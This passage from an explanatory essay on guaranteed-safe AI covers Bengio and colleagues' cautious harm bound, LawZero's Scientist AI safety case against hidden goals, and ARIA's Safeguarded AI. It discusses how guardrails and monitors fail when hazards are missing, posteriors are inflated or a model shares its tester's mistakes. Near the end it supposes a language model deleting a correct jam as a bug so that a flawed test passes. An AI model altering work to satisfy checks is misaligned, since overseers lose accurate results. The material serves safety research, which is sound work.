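Averaging can also outvote a correct theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the candidate theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, the average will understate the danger. They therefore use the highest estimate from any plausible theory. Let H be the harm, x the situation and proposed action, D the data so far and τ* the true theory. Then

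P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ max P(H | x, τ, D),

where the maximum is over all plausible theories τ. To find these, rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

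Suppose the engineer wants 95 per cent confidence, so δ is 0.05. If the program with the jam is true, its prior weight of 0.1 means α must be below 0.005. The program's posterior of 0.079 is well above that cut-off, so it counts as plausible and the bound is 15.3 per cent. The bound would still be 15.3 per cent with a prior weight of 0.01 and a correspondingly smaller α, so it is less sensitive to the prior than the average is.

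The drawback is excessive caution. Suppose the engineer also gives a weight of 0.01 to a program whose drain jams once in 100 openings, and lowers the jam-free program's weight to 0.89. After the same clean record, the new program's posterior is only 0.0008, but it predicts an overflow with probability 81 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence even if this program is true, she needs an α below 0.0005. With such an α, the program counts as plausible and raises the bound to 81 per cent.

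Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten actions, whose average rewards depended on one of 1,024 possible hidden vectors. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the agent "died" and the episode ended. A guardrail blocked actions whose estimated chance of death was too high. With a small α, the guardrail based on the bound blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the averaged risk.

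### When no candidate includes the hazard

The theorem requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero, and the simulation met this condition by design. If none of the engineer's programs includes a jam, they all predict zero risk, so the average and maximum of their predictions are zero.

| Method after 258 clean openings | Estimated risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| One accepted program, without the jam | 0 |
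| Average, with a prior weight of 0.1 on the jam | 1.2% |
| Most cautious plausible program | 15.3% |
| Any number of programs, none with a jam | 0 |

More data would not help until a drain jammed, because every program assigns jams zero probability. Observing a jam would make Bayes' rule divide by zero, which would show the engineer that all her programs were wrong. But half of all jams overflow the tank immediately, so she might find out too late to prevent an overflow.

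A language model could easily produce such a set. In Aguilar Martín's chess experiment, all 120 runs from the incomplete rules produced programs without the tiebreak, so averaging over them would have been no better than using one. The engineer could add a program in which the drain fails for some unnamed reason, but someone would have to think of doing so. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, instead of one program that describes the whole world correctly.

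The posterior can also be wrong. Karwowski and colleagues connect their work on inflated scores to Scientist AI because Scientist AI needs a language for its theories, and probabilistic programs are a leading candidate. If the program without the jam doubled its own score ten times, the posterior of the program with the jam would fall from 0.079 to 0.00008. The program with the jam would then no longer count as plausible at an α of 0.004, and the bound would be zero.

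Another problem is that a correct and an incorrect theory of harm can predict the same data. For example, harm might mean an overflow under the first theory and an overflow alarm under the second. As long as the alarm works, no amount of data can show which is correct. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories remain plausible until the alarm first fails. A guardrail that uses the more cautious estimate could then block an agent from disabling the alarm, provided that disabling it is harmful under the first theory.

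### LawZero's current design

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its current design, which uses a neural network rather than a list of programs. The network, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code is true. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, which the Predictor also rates. A reader therefore gets statements with probabilities, and not necessarily a program that an interpreter can run or a model checker can check.

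The training data would distinguish facts from claims. If a manufacturer claims in a brochure that its drains never jam, the Predictor would learn that the manufacturer made the claim and would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so that it has no incentive to influence the world.

The safety case, which concerns hidden goals, bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by multiplying two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but do not measure them. They also specify what the step that separates facts from claims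 must achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. It excludes honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, such as overlooking a drain jam. Safety is also relative to the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. In LawZero's announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organisation's head of research calls the system "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI, but the announcement also says that the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

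### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the largest programme described here. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), which set out the programme's original ambition, predicted that people would eventually build auditable models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions for human flourishing, and that these models could support proofs of safety.

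The programme now focuses on tools and cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says it dropped plans to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work to the tools. She also says that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

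It is easier to prove things about software than about a hospital or a river, because the code being verified is itself part of the system. Ammann cites earlier work in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. She hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. She describes scientific modelling as a further frontier, where the goal may have to change from correctness to consistency. The programme ends in late 2027, and its thesis doesn't yet report a generated world model that supports a safety guarantee for a physical system.

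Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit those most carefully. ARIA is therefore funding ways to show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also wants software that compares observations with the model while the system runs.

That last safeguard would help only slightly with the tank. Suppose a monitor compares the real tank with the program that omits the jam, and permanently shuts off the inflow at the first mismatch. The monitor prevents an overflow only if the first jam leaves the level at 2. Most overflows happen on the first jam, so the risk over 1,000 steps falls only from 15.3 to about 14 per cent. A monitor helps much more with faults that can be detected before they cause harm.

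### Can anyone model the real world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs work on fully specified rules and symbols, which we rarely have for the real world. He says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, sufficiently accurate models and data would be very hard to obtain. He therefore advises extreme scepticism towards claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

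Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. For bridges, he said, engineers have building rules, tables of material properties, and a good idea of where their models apply. A proof assistant could check that an AI's bridge design follows those rules. He also argued that physicists know the fundamental laws that govern everyday conditions, and that people can often prove a limit on a system's behaviour without simulating it in detail.

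Omohundro's argument is strongest for things that people design. An engineer who doubts her model of the drain can add an overflow pipe large enough for the full inflow. The proof that the tank can't overflow then depends on the pipe rather than on how often the drain jams. The argument is much weaker for harms that can spread through systems nobody designed as a whole, such as an economy or an ecosystem. A modeller also can't learn from the laws of physics alone which drains are likely to jam.

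The history of bridges supports both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade later. They credit the improvement to a deeper theory of engineering. Good models can therefore make a technology very safe. But engineers had many collapses to learn from, and waiting for failures would be an unacceptable way to discover missing rules in a model meant to prevent a catastrophe.

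*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the related objection that even with a world model, a specification and a verifier, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather put the effort into threat modelling, or listing what could go wrong and why. A program can add to such a list by showing how likely the threats are to cause harm in combination.

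Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that the verifier can account for uncertainty about the model, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. These are good reasons to write a model, but they don't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to use. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict only what its plan depends on, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every way the system could cause serious harm. People may also be unable to read the AI's model.

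### Programs and networks as checks on each other

Researchers who prefer learned predictors can point out that a rough estimate of a hazard is more useful than an exact calculation that leaves it out. A network trained on maintenance reports might predict drain jams without anyone writing a rule for them, but its users would have no short list of assumptions to audit.

An engineer could, to some extent, use the program and the network to check each other by running both on the same situations and investigating where they disagree. If the network gives a 0.2 per cent chance that the level stays at 2 after the drain opens and the program gives zero, she has a reason to look for a fault that the program omits. She can also use the program to catch network predictions that break known rules, such as a level of 4. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow one system to combine rigorous models of its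 machinery with weaker models of the people around it.

Agreement is good evidence only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for redundant parts. If each of two parts fails at most one time in n and their failures are independent, both fail at most one time in n². Suppose a language model leaves the jam out of one program in ten, and a tester overlooks jams one time in ten. If these mistakes are independent, both happen in one case in 100. If the tester is the same language model and overlooks the jam whenever the program leaves it out, both happen in one case in ten, so the test adds no protection against this error.

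A shared mistake can even make a test reject the correct program. A language model that believes drains never jam might write this:

```python
for _ in range(10_000):
    assert step(2) == 1           # opening the drain lowers the level
```

The program without the jam always passes, while the correct program almost always fails because it is likely to produce about ten jams in 10,000 openings. The language model would then receive an error message and might remove the jam as a bug.

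Using a different language model for the tests may help, but many models are trained on similar text, and both may be given the same incomplete description. There seems to be no published measurement of how often the model that writes a world model and the model that tests it leave out the same thing. Evidence from other sources is safer, such as operating records that the writing model was not given, or a hazard list from a maintenance engineer who has not read the program.

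Dalrymple says in the ARIA interview that a proof assistant's kernel is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. But if a language model writes the world model, the specification and the proof, it can still leave the same thing out of both the world model and the specification, and the kernel can't detect that omission.
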